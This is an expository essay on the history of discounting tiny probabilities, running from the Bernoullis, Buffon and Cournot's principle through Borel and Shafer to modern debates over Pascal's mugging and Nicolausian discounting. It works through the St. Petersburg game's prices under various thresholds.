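# Cournot's principle and moral certainty: cutting off the St. Petersburg game by ignoring tiny probabilities

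## The coin game and Buffon's limit on probabilities worth counting, 1713–1777

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until heads appears. The prize is 1 unit if heads appears on the first toss, and it doubles with each additional toss needed. Mathematicians of the early eighteenth century priced gambles by their expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. For this game the sum is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even 20 units to play, a mismatch known as the St. Petersburg paradox.

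One old answer to the St. Petersburg game is to ignore very improbable outcomes. The enormous prizes come only at the end of very long games, which almost never occur. If a player may treat such games as impossible, the expected winnings are finite and small. Treating them as impossible can mean two things. One is that a very improbable event will not happen, a claim about the world that later writers named Cournot's principle after the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. The other is that people should ignore such an event when choosing, even if it might happen. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, but the writers who first tried this answer often switched between them without saying so.

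### Half a unit for every toss

Heads first appears on toss number k when the k − 1 tosses before it all come up tails. The probability of that is 1/2ᵏ, and the prize is 2ᵏ⁻¹. Multiply the two and the result is 1/2, whatever k is:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

Because the number of tosses has no limit, the sum grows without bound. Yet half of all games pay 1 unit, and three quarters pay 2 or less. Justifying a price of 20 units takes forty terms of the sum, and the fortieth represents a prize of about 550 billion units with a probability of about one in a trillion.

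### A judge's rule, and the nephew who applied it to a gamble

The notion of moral certainty is older than the game. In the foreword to Bernoulli (2005), *On the Law of Large Numbers*, the translator Oscar Sheynin dates it to about 1400 and credits Descartes with bringing it into general use. The Basel mathematician Jacob Bernoulli placed it on a numerical scale in *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713). He wrote that a thing is morally certain when its probability is so close to full certainty that no one could notice the difference, and morally impossible when its probability is only as large as that difference. So if 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, anything with a probability of 1/1000 is morally impossible.

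Bernoulli had courts in mind. One of his general rules was to proportion belief to probability and never treat the merely more probable as certain. His next rule made an exception. Because complete certainty is rare, "necessity and use" require people to treat the morally certain as absolutely certain. He proposed that the magistrates fix the level of moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge would have a reference point and could not favour one side. The level is thus a convention for deciding whether something is true. Bernoulli did not discuss what to do when the stakes grow as fast as the probability shrinks.

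His nephew Nicolas did, in an exchange that began with a letter of 9 September 1713 to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort (Bernoulli and Montmort, 2013, *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*). In Nicolas's version, B throws a die until a six appears and receives 1, 2, 4, 8 or more coins, depending on the number of throws. Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult. In February 1714 Nicolas told him that he would have done well to try it, because the usual algebra gives B's expectation as −1/4, which Nicolas took to mean something "more than infinity". Anyone who paid such a sum would be sure to lose. Nicolas concluded that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expectation. He thought the same held for big lotteries, where a ticket must be worth less than its arithmetical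 share of the prizes. Montmort could not bring himself to give up the rule of expectation. He promised a full reply, pleaded that he was "absent-minded and lazy", and seems never to have sent one.

The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer introduced the coin when he simplified the problem in a letter to Nicolas in May 1728. He attributed the paradox to counting money at face value, whereas a sensible person values a sum by the use he can make of it. Cramer therefore supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 17 million, would please him no more than 2²⁴ itself, which reduces the game's value to 13. If pleasure instead grows as the square root of the sum, the value falls below 3. Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli developed a fuller theory of this kind, in which each addition to a fortune matters in inverse proportion to the fortune already there. He published it in 1738 in the journal of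 the Petersburg academy, from which the game takes its name. Neugebauer reports in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that, on Daniel's theory, the game is worth 2 ducats to someone with nothing, about 4 to someone with 100 ducats and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

Nicolas thought both men had misidentified why people refuse to pay 20 coins. He told Cramer in July 1728 that people refuse because they would have only a very small chance of coming out ahead and regard the loss as morally certain. They do not consider whether a hundred million coins would bring much more pleasure than ten million. He then tried to find the probability below which an outcome no longer counts, but had difficulty fixing it. The limit has "a certain latitude", he wrote, and nobody can say why 1/100 should count as nothing if 1/99 does not.

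He still offered a figure. Suppose a man of good sense will not pay 20 coins because he considers it morally impossible to win that much. The prizes above 20 are 32, 64, 128 and so on, with probabilities 1/64, 1/128, 1/256 and so on, which add up to 1/32, so he counts a probability of 1/32 as zero. Dropping every term with a probability of 1/32 or less leaves four terms, which add up to 2. In a 1732 letter to Daniel, Nicolas kept the term whose probability is exactly 1/32 and got 2½.

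Nicolas infers a threshold from the refusal to pay 20 and then uses it to compute a price, so the threshold cannot also explain the refusal. He also applies the threshold inconsistently. He first compares it with the combined probability of all the large prizes, but then applies it to each prize separately, which is why the 16-coin prize, well under 20, dropped out in 1728. Cramer raised a different objection, answering that he could consult himself to learn how much wealth would satisfy him but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

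### The man of fifty-six

The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon believed he could fix that point from mortality tables. He heard of the game from Cramer in Geneva in 1730 and published his solution in an essay in 1777. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated the essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. They think Buffon very likely knew of Nicolas's earlier appeal to moral certainty, though he does not mention it.

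Buffon considers the fear of death the strongest of all fears and proposes it as the unit for measuring every other fear and hope. In his tables, the odds that a man of 56 will live through the next day are 10,189 to 1. A healthy man of that age, with his reason and experience at full strength, does not worry in the morning that he will be dead by night. Buffon concludes that any probability this small "must be regarded as zero", and he rounds the limit to 1/10,000. Hope differs from fear only in sign, so the same limit applies to prizes. On this view, a man with one ticket in a lottery of ten thousand blanks and a single prize should count his hope of winning as zero.

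Buffon adds, as a taunt, that if the lottery ran every day and the man kept buying tickets, one could bet him at even odds that he would die before he won. The arithmetic is fair enough, but it works only because daily chances of about one in ten thousand add up over the years, which they could not do if each day's chance of winning or dying were really zero.

Buffon sent the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who approved of the method but thought the probability should be lower. Bernoulli wrote in March 1762 that the mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. Healthy people, who do not worry about dying, face a lower risk, so he suggested a limit closer to 1/100,000. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be "a little more than ten thousand" to one, but he saw hardly any need to go as far as a hundred thousand and said the difference changed none of his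 main conclusions.

In article IX Buffon takes up a more awkward objection, that people do act as if they might die today. A man who accepts a large deposit from a friend writes a note about it the same day, and a man who loves someone does not wait even a day to take the steps that will secure her happiness. Buffon answers that we often do more for others than for ourselves, and that the man writes the note for the owner's peace of mind, not because he fears dying. This does not seem to answer the objection. The note gives the owner peace of mind only because the man holding the money might die before he returns it, and if that chance counted for nothing the note would be pointless. The example suggests that people ignore a chance of 1/10,000 when there is no easy way to guard against it, and act on it when there is.

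Another objection in the same article is that hope seems to arise at lower probabilities than fear does, and that feelings may not track probability at all. Buffon replies that he is measuring a wise man's reasons for the feelings, and that the feelings themselves do not matter. But he based his limit on a healthy man's lack of fear, which shows only which probabilities such a man ignores. Buffon gives no argument that the man is right to ignore them, or that he is right to do so for every prize, however large.

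### Five écus

In Buffon's version the unit is the écu, a silver coin, and he says that no man of common sense would give twenty écus to play, or even ten. He explains the gap between that judgment and the infinite sum by counting probabilities below 1/10,000 as zero and by arguing that money loses value as it accumulates. He also points out that a game reaching the thirtieth toss would pay more than 500 million écus, perhaps all the money in France, so nobody could cover the later prizes. The first thirty terms add up to 15 écus, which is still more than a sensible man would give.

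To get a lower value for the game, Buffon had a child toss a coin through 2,048 complete games. They paid 10,057 écus in all, or 4.91 a game. A little over half the games paid a single écu, and the six best paid 256 each. Neugebauer's survey lists later repetitions of the experiment. Fourteen of them, most done on a computer, averaged 7.3 écus a game, and another thousand computer runs of the whole experiment averaged 9.8.

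The averages vary because they depend on how many games one plays, as Buffon himself noticed. In 2,048 games one expects about 1,024 to end at the first toss, 512 at the second, and so on down to a single game that pays 1,024 écus, for an average of roughly five and a half écus a game. For 512 games the average is four and a half, and for about a million it is ten. Buffon's defence was that nobody could play a million games, since at two minutes each and six hours a day they would take more than 13 years. He was right about that, but the value of a single game does not follow from how many games a person can play.

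Buffon next turned to the value of money. He looked for a series of "moral" values that would make the game worth five écus, and found that each doubling of a sum should multiply its value by 9/5 instead of 2. The infinite sum is then exactly five, because he chose the ratio to give that result.

Buffon returns to the limit on small probabilities only in article XX, where he gives a different number. He argues that the fear of death is so much stronger than other feelings that, for ordinary hopes and fears, one may treat even 1/1,000 as almost zero. The tenth term of the game has a probability of 1/1,024, so "we must neglect all the following terms". Ten terms at half an écu each make five écus, which agrees with Buffon's estimate, and he takes this as confirmation.

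It confirms rather little. The tenth term is itself below 1/1,000, so a strict reading of his rule leaves nine terms and a price of 4.5. With the limit he had actually argued for, 1/10,000, the price would be 6.5. His two corrections also no longer give five écus when combined. He gets five from the falling value of money if he counts every term, and five from stopping after the tenth term if money keeps its full value. He believed in both causes, so he should have applied both, which gives only about 3.3.

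### When the threshold sets the price

In general, suppose we keep only the terms whose probability is at least some threshold t. The truncated game is then worth k/2, where k is the number of terms kept, which is the largest whole number for which 1/2ᵏ is at least t. Because the probabilities halve at each step, k grows very slowly as the threshold drops. Lowering it from 1/10,000 to Daniel Bernoulli's 1/100,000 adds three terms and raises the price from 6.5 to 8, so Buffon was right that their disagreement hardly mattered, at least for this game.

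It matters a great deal if the prizes rise faster. Suppose the prizes are 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, with the same coin. The terms of the sum are then 1/2, 1, 2, 4, …, and the first k of them add up to (2ᵏ − 1)/2. The table compares the two games. Its figures, like those for the die further on, were calculated for this report.

| Threshold | Terms kept | Price with prizes 1, 2, 4, … | Price with prizes 1, 4, 16, … |
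|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000, applied strictly | 9 | 4.5 | 255.5 |
| 1/1,024, Buffon's actual cut | 10 | 5 | 511.5 |
| 1/10,000 | 13 | 6.5 | 4,095.5 |
| 1/100,000 | 16 | 8 | 32,767.5 |

One more term adds half a unit to the price in the original game, but in the steeper game it doubles the price and adds half a unit. The choice between Buffon's two limits, which he treated as a detail, therefore determines whether a player of the steeper game should pay about 500 units or about 4,000. Neither the mortality tables nor common sense is precise enough to settle that choice. Hey and colleagues credit Buffon with arguments that still work for games with much steeper prizes, partly because he treats small probabilities as zero. This is correct in that the cut always leaves a finite sum, but that sum is not necessarily a sensible price.

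Nicolas's first version, with the die, already behaves this way, because a six is slow to arrive while the prize keeps doubling. A threshold of 1/1,000 leaves the die game worth about 680,000 coins, and one of 1/10,000 leaves it worth over 300 million. Cramer switched to a coin for simplicity, and happened to produce the version in which the threshold matters least.

The rival answer also has a weakness. If the prizes are 1, 4, 16, …, Cramer's square roots are 1, 2, 4, …, and the sum is infinite again. Daniel Bernoulli's rule still gives a finite price, which is 4 for a player who starts with nothing.

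### D'Alembert and the run that never comes

Buffon's limit concerns what a wise man should attend to. He accepted that the long games could occur, writing that it is possible "mathematically" and "even physically" to toss a coin a hundred times without ending the game. He also insisted that earlier results do not affect later ones, so a card that has won three times running is no less likely to win a fourth.

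In *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1761), the mathematician Jean d'Alembert went further by separating what is metaphysically possible, meaning free of absurdity, from what is physically possible, meaning within the ordinary course of events. A hundred double sixes in a row are only metaphysically possible, he argued, because "this has never happened, & will never happen". He too recommended treating very small probabilities as zero, and he raised a question that applies to any threshold. If 1/1,000 counts as zero, how can 1/999 keep its full value? And if 1/999 should lose some of its value, by what law?

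D'Alembert's considered reason for excluding the long run, explained in *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768), was that nature never repeats the same event a very great number of times. He did not rely on the run's small probability, because any particular mixed sequence of a hundred heads and tails is exactly as improbable as a hundred heads, and yet some sequence has to come up. Buffon accepted the calculated probabilities but declined to count the smallest, whereas d'Alembert thought the calculation itself was wrong about the physical world, because it gives a uniform run as good a chance as any particular mixed sequence. He suspected that after three heads in a row tails really is more likely.

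D'Alembert's evidence is thin. A hundred successive heads should turn up about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the ordinary theory also predicts that nobody will have seen such a run. Shorter runs do occur, and the longest in Neugebauer's survey was 28 tails. Excluding long runs also still leaves the price of the game too high. In *Doubts and Questions on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1767), d'Alembert rejected runs of 50 or 100 but declined to set a limit. If only games longer than 50 tosses are excluded and the other chances stay the same, the game is still worth 25 écus, but d'Alembert thought nobody would risk five. He therefore had to suppose that the chances of shorter runs shrink as well, by a law that he admitted he could not state and believed nobody else could either.

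Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, write that d'Alembert "muddled matters" by doubting that long runs are possible. Later writers used his phrase "physically impossible" for different reasons. Cournot applied it in 1843 to events of vanishingly small probability, whatever their pattern, and Émile Borel later attached numbers to the idea.

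## Cournot's principle and what it does to the game, 1843 to the present

Cournot's best-known example of a physically impossible event is a heavy cone balanced on its tip. Geometry allows this, but nobody expects to see it. *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (Cournot, 2019), a translation of his 1843 treatise, explains why by considering someone who tries to mark the centre of a circle. The eye and instruments can guide the point only to within a small area around the centre. Inside that area, blind causes determine where it falls, among infinitely many places of which only one is right. Hitting that place is like drawing, blindfolded, the only white ball from an urn that also holds infinitely many black ones. Cournot applied the same reasoning to the cone, and he defined a physically impossible event as one whose mathematical probability is infinitely small.

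Cournot wanted the definition to help answer a question he asks earlier in the same chapter, whether probability theory is only a mental game or describes laws that govern the real world. His answer relies on Jacob Bernoulli's theorem that, over a long series of trials, the frequency of an event very probably comes close to its probability. If the trials go on without end, the probability of a gap of any given size between the two becomes infinitely small. Such a gap is then physically impossible, so a probability stands for a frequency observers will actually find. Shafer and Vovk (2006) write in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that Cournot seems to have been the first to say explicitly that probability theory gains empirical meaning only in this way.

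### One outcome fewer, and the same sum

In the St. Petersburg game, Cournot's definition rules out only the outcome in which tails comes up forever, because its probability is smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every n. We can therefore be sure that heads will eventually turn up. But the endless game never pays a prize, so ruling it out doesn't change the expected value. Each half-unit in the sum comes from a game that ends. A game that ends at toss 200, for example, has a probability of 1/2²⁰⁰, which is extremely small but not infinitely small, so its half-unit stays in the sum. The expected value is therefore still infinite under the strict version of Cournot's principle.

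Nicolas Bernoulli's point to Montmort, that anyone who paid an infinite sum would be sure to lose, gives no reason to refuse any particular finite price, however high.

Cournot did not always keep to his strict definition. Discussing quantities with no sharp upper limit, such as the length of a human life, he grants that the probability of living to 110, 120 or 130 is not exactly zero, but says that in practice one may treat it as zero and disregard such ages as physically impossible. This looser sense would cut the game short, but Cournot allows it only when dropping the far end of the curve causes no appreciable error. Ages meet this condition. A person of 120 has lived only one and a half times as long as a person of 80 and is vastly rarer, so leaving out everyone over 110 barely changes the average length of life. The game does not meet it, because the prize doubles every time the probability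 halves. Wherever we stop, the terms we drop add up to infinity, while the terms we keep add up to a few units.

### A ticket for each toss

Cournot's solution to the game does not use physical impossibility. In his version Peter and Paul throw dice instead of a coin, but the chances are the same, and so are the prizes, which he gives in francs. He first dismisses moral expectation, as theories like Cramer's and Daniel Bernoulli's are called. He agrees that a given sum matters less to someone with a larger fortune, but he considers every formula for this arbitrary.

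Cournot then takes up a remark by the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, who argued, much as Buffon had, that Peter cannot pay more than he has. If Peter has 50 million francs, he cannot honestly promise to play beyond the 26th throw, because at the 27th he would owe 67,108,864. If play stops there, Paul's chances are worth 13 francs. If Paul instead takes Peter's whole fortune whenever the game runs past the 26th throw, Cournot puts the value at no more than 13.5 francs. The correct figure is about 13.75, since one chance in 67,108,864 of winning 50 million francs is worth roughly 75 centimes.

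Cournot does not think Poisson fully resolved the problem, because what a thing is worth and whether the debtor can pay are separate questions. He therefore replaces Peter with a state lottery, whose solvency nobody doubts. The lottery sells numbered tickets. Ticket 1 pays 1 franc if the game ends at the first throw, ticket 2 pays 2 francs if it ends at the second, ticket 3 pays 4 francs if it ends at the third, and so on. Each ticket has an expected value of half a franc, and a person who buys one of every number is in exactly Paul's position. The low numbers sell easily, even for more than half a franc. But eventually there are no buyers for a number, or so few that the administration withdraws it.

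Cournot does not say what that number would be, but he describes a precedent. The *quine*, a bet on all five numbers drawn in the old Lottery of France, had a 1 in 43,949,268 chance of winning and paid a million times the stake. The administration eventually dropped it, perhaps because too few people played it. Cournot adds that nobody would want to speculate on a chance of one in 10⁸ or 10⁹. If the limit is the chance of winning the *quine*, 25 tickets would sell and the game would be worth 12.5 francs. Limits of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ give 13 and 14.5 francs.

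Buyers determine where the game is cut off here. Ticket 26 still carries a real chance of 33 million francs, and it drops out only because nobody wants it. The *quine* is weak evidence that people refuse such chances merely because they are small, since players may have stayed away because the bet cost about 44 times what it was worth. Some national lotteries now sell millions of tickets on jackpot chances smaller than one in a hundred million, so Cournot also seems to have been wrong about what people will buy. Even when a ticket finds no buyer, we would still want to know why people refuse to pay half a franc for it. The original puzzle was why people refuse to pay much for the whole game, and Cournot has divided that refusal into many small ones without explaining any of them.

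### From the infinitely small to one in a million

In the early twentieth century, the French mathematicians Borel, Jacques Hadamard and Paul Lévy relaxed the principle by treating events of small, rather than infinitely small, probability as impossible in practice. Lévy gave the clearest account of why in a 1925 book. He argued that the notion of equally likely cases is enough for the mathematics but yields only subjective probabilities. These acquire practical significance once we accept that a very unlikely event will not happen. Bernoulli's theorem then lets us measure a probability as we would a length or a weight. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms became the standard foundation of probability theory, adopted the same idea as one of two principles for applying them. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, credits the mathematician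 Maurice Fréchet with coining the name "Cournot's principle" in 1949.

Fréchet also distinguished a strong form of the principle from a weak one. In the strong form, which Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov accepted, an event of very small probability singled out before a trial will not happen on that trial. In the weak form, which Fréchet preferred, such events happen only rarely over many repeated trials.

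The weak form does not change the expected value of the St. Petersburg game. It means only that long games are rare, and the expected value already accounts for that by multiplying each prize by its probability. To truncate the sum, we need the strong form, which implies that the particular game about to start will not reach, say, a thirtieth toss.

The strong form also needs a threshold below which a probability counts as negligible. Borel proposed 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. If we drop every term of the game whose probability is below a given threshold, as in the last section, we get these prices.

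| Borel's scale | Threshold | Terms kept | Price of the game | Largest prize kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁶ | 19 | 9.5 | 262,144 |
| Terrestrial | 10⁻¹⁵ | 49 | 24.5 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Cosmic | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 166 | 83 | about 4.7 × 10⁴⁹ |

One person playing one game would presumably use the human scale, which gives a price of 9.5 units. That is believable, and just under the ten écus that Buffon considered too much to pay.

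German writers objected to the principle itself. The philosopher Johannes von Kries argued in 1886 that anyone who treats a very improbable event as impossible is repeating d'Alembert's mistake. In his view, Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large gap between frequency and probability is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of heads. It doesn't establish whether the gap will occur. Emanuel Czuber, in an influential textbook, listed Jacob Bernoulli, d'Alembert and Buffon among the advocates of moral certainty and said they were all wrong, because an event can happen however small its probability. Mathematicians writing in German did accept that an event of probability zero is impossible, but this is Cournot's strict version of the principle, which leaves the game's expected value infinite.

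Shafer and Vovk suggest that the disagreement between Cournot and von Kries can be seen as a quibble about words, since both would proceed as if the improbable event will not happen. That is reasonable when the question is whether to trust an observed frequency. The disagreement matters more in the St. Petersburg game, because if a thirty-toss game can happen, the half-unit it contributes belongs in the expected value.

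### A lottery that somebody wins

Czuber was right about some events. As d'Alembert knew, some sequence of tosses has to come up, however improbable each one is. Each sequence of twenty tosses has a probability slightly below one in a million, so on Borel's human scale, whichever one comes up should not have happened. This is why supporters of the strong form restrict it to events singled out in advance. Someone who names a sequence beforehand can expect to be wrong, but reading it off afterwards is not a prediction. Cournot makes a similar point about continuous quantities. Some exact value has to occur even though each has an infinitely small probability, but it is physically impossible to win a bet on one particular value.

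The restriction also makes the principle useful for testing. If someone names a very unlikely event in advance and it happens, a statistician can reject the probabilities that made it unlikely. A player who sees thirty tails in a row would be right to suspect the coin, but the bank would still owe him over a billion units once heads appeared.

A difficulty remains even when the event is named first. A draw of five numbers out of ninety, the draw behind the *quine*, has 43,949,268 possible combinations. Each has a probability far below 10⁻⁶, so before the draw we can predict of each that it will not come up, but one of those predictions has to fail. This is the lottery paradox. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, says that many mathematicians and philosophers, perhaps most, now regard it as a decisive objection. He quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call the principle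 "a remarkably persistent fallacy" and wonder whether its distinguished supporters were partly brushing off questions of interpretation.

The paradox causes little trouble in the St. Petersburg game, because the probabilities fall so quickly. If we treat every ending from the twentieth toss onwards as impossible, the total probability we ignore is 1/2¹⁹, or about one in 524,000. That is nearly as safe as ruling out only an ending on the twentieth toss. But in a lottery with 44 million equally likely results, ruling out each result rules out everything. The safety of the cut therefore depends on how we divide up the outcomes, and the same difficulty arises when the threshold becomes a rule for choice.

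### Predictions and bets

Shafer is the principle's main living defender. In his working paper "That's what all the old guys said", he quotes nearly a hundred scholars from almost a thousand years, most of whom advocated the principle in one form or another. He asks why the lottery paradox was not a problem for any of them before about 1960. Part of his answer is that they thought about certainty differently. Unlike later mathematicians, they also did not start by assigning a probability to every possible outcome.

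Shafer proposes replacing practical certainty with prediction. He treats every probability as a forecast, in the sense that one can forecast an inch of rain without expecting exactly an inch. A prediction is a firmer commitment, made in advance, and a person has time for only a limited number of them, so nobody can make the millions of separate predictions that the lottery paradox requires. Shafer therefore allows predictions only where the high probability is simple, meaning that a simple betting strategy proves it.

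In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville published the link between probabilities and betting strategies. Suppose a bettor can bet on each toss at the odds implied by the probabilities, and must choose his stakes so that his capital can never fall below zero. Ville proved that for any event with probability at most ε, there is a strategy that multiplies the bettor's capital by at least 1/ε if the event happens. Conversely, whatever strategy he follows, the probability that his capital ever reaches 1/ε times its starting value is at most ε. Shafer therefore restates the principle that an improbable event will not happen as the principle that a strategy that avoids any risk of bankruptcy will not multiply the bettor's capital by a large factor.

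The strategy for a run of tails is to start with 1 unit and stake everything on tails at every toss. After twenty tails the bettor has 1,048,576 units, and at the first heads he loses everything. The St. Petersburg prize equals what he had just before the first heads. The betting version therefore supports the prediction that the player will not win a large prize. The chance of winning M units or more is never greater than 1/M.

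It does not supply a price, though. In Shafer's more general version, the bettor can buy any payoff at its expected value, provided that value exists. The St. Petersburg prize has no finite expected value, so the bettor cannot buy it this way. He also cannot build the prize from separate bets on the tosses, because he would need to know when to stop.

### Selling the game

It is easy to move from predicting that a very improbable event will not happen to giving it no weight in decisions. Cournot and von Kries would both have acted as if such an event will not occur. According to Shafer, even the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who deplored the principle, did not really disagree with acting this way. He thought it followed from the meaning of subjective probability. Ignoring the event is usually harmless because little depends on it, but this looks much worse for the seller of the St.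 Petersburg game, who owes an enormous prize if a very long run of tosses occurs.

Suppose a banker ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million. He values the payout at 9.5 units, so he should be glad to sell the game for 10. He predicts that he will pay out less than half a million units, and he will almost certainly be right. Yet he has accepted a liability with no upper limit for an apparent profit of half a unit.

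Cournot describes a smaller version of this bargain when he discusses gambling systems. In a fair game, he says, no system can give a player odds of 100 to 1 in favour of gaining a franc without a 1 in 100 risk of losing 100 francs. A player who doubles his stake after every loss, and can afford twenty losses in a row, wins one franc unless all twenty occur. That losing run has a probability of just under one in a million and costs him 1,048,575 francs. If he gives it no weight, he treats the franc as certain and should be willing to pay 90 centimes to play. Cournot counted the rare loss at its full value, although he let the market discard very small chances of a prize.

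A prediction that an unlikely disaster will not happen takes no account of how much we lose if it does. Neugebauer mentions the fear in 2008 that the new particle collider at Geneva might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. Specialists dismissed this as "baloney", and nothing suggests they were wrong. But suppose the best estimate of the risk had been one in a million. With nearly seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to about 6,700 expected deaths. At a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, the figure is seven millionths of one death. In either case an observer could predict that the Earth would survive, and would very probably be right, but only the higher risk would have been a strong reason not to switch the machine on.

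Lowering the threshold when more is at stake would make the weight of a small probability depend on the stakes, which multiplying the two was already meant to do. A single threshold for every decision would have to be low enough for the collider. At 10⁻¹⁵, the fair price of the St. Petersburg game is 24.5 units, and hardly anyone would pay even 20.

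## The threshold returns as a rule for choice, 2007–2019

In *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets denote repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3, which has one caret fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high.

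Yudkowsky asked how this threat would look to a reasoner who sets probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. Each extra bit in the shortest program that produces a hypothesis halves its initial probability. Magic powers take many bits to specify, so the threat starts out extremely improbable. But a short program can produce an enormous number, so the number of threatened victims can grow far faster than the threat's probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an artificial intelligence built to reason this way would follow the calculation where a person would dismiss the threat. He wondered whether he was simply ignoring small probabilities himself, but he did not propose that as a solution. He left the problem open, though he also considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation. He called this a hack, since it might also favour the view that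 the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

### A wallet for a thousand quadrillion happy days

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be 1 chance in 1,000 of getting back 100 livres for his 10, but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts the mugger has that much. Ordinary promises become less credible as they get larger. The mugger then claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. A larger gift would be no harder for him than a smaller one, so Pascal loses this reason to doubt larger promises more.

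Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has the powers he claims at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he has them and will also keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be an even trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

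In the mugging, as in the St. Petersburg game, the prize grows at least as fast as its probability shrinks. The mugger's prize can grow even faster than the game's relative to its probability, because Pascal doesn't lower his probability estimate when the offer rises a hundredfold. Anyone who accepts such reasoning at every probability, however small, accepts fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance.

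Unlike the St. Petersburg game, which is an infinite sum of small terms with odds that anyone can calculate, the mugging is a single finite term whose probability Pascal has to guess. He can therefore escape by changing his guess. If he always put the chance of receiving N extra days below 1 in N, no promise would be worth his wallet. A player of the St. Petersburg game can't do the same, because the chance of thirty tails in a row is fixed.

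A mugger could also offer the St. Petersburg game itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's point that the paradox is contagious, in the sense that any positive probability that the bank will honour its promise gives the offer infinite expected value. Poisson's objection that no bank could pay would therefore need to be certain, not just very probable.

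The fact that extra money matters less to the rich doesn't help either. Bostrom's Pascal values every happy day equally, and modern versions of the game set their prizes directly in utility, a measure of how much the player values an outcome. One remaining remedy is to cap utility, but if the cap is high enough, Pascal still hands over his wallet. Another is to ignore small probabilities.

### Smith's permission and Monton's requirement

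In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), the Australian philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith approached small probabilities through the Pasadena game, which Hájek and Harris Nover had introduced a decade earlier. The player again tosses a coin until heads appears, but the possible payoffs alternate between gains and losses: +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on. The terms of the expected value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …. Their sum approaches 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can make it approach any number, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one.

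Smith answers that rationality does not require anyone to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. For each gamble, there is some positive threshold below which the chooser may ignore outcomes. The chooser then calculates expected value as if one of the remaining outcomes must occur, which scales their probabilities up to add to 1. With a threshold of 1/10,000, thirteen terms of the Pasadena game remain, and they add up to about 0.73 in any order. The St. Petersburg game comes to 6.5 units, as before, because the rescaling adds less than a thousandth of a unit.

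Smith argues that a rule for practical activity cannot demand infinite precision, so there must be some margin of tolerance within which a person still counts as following it. That seems right for cutting a plank for a table, where a millimetre makes no difference. It is less convincing for the St. Petersburg game, because the outcomes within the margin contribute nearly all of the expected value. Smith would have to show that a person may ignore outcomes because they are improbable, even when ignoring them completely changes the answer.

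The rule also permits players to ignore tiny probabilities but does not require it. A player can rationally refuse to pay 20 units, or pick a tiny threshold and pay 500. Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that Smith allows the threshold to differ between situations and leaves open whether it applies to gambles with only finitely many outcomes. If it does not, the rule gives Pascal no grounds for refusing the mugger in Pascal's mugging. In 2016 Smith defended the idea, under the name "rationally negligible probabilities", against an objection about repeated choices.

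In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the American philosopher Bradley Monton made ignoring tiny probabilities a requirement rather than a permission. His rule, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, is that "small probabilities should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility". The rule is named after Nicolas Bernoulli, who had told Montmort much the same thing. Monton argues that people who maximize expected utility without this discounting will pay almost anything for the St. Petersburg game or the mugger's promise, and will needlessly end up poor.

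In a more extreme case from Kosonen, Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin. On heads he will create a vast number of happy planets, and on tails everyone on Earth will suffer for fifty years. He will repeat the offer every fifty years, 20 million times in all, but the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex. If the reward is large enough, a maximizer accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years. This undercuts a common argument for maximizing expected value, that it is overwhelmingly likely to work out best in the long run, because here refusing is overwhelmingly likely to work out best. It does not follow that an improbable reward should have no weight, since someone could give it less than full weight and still refuse.

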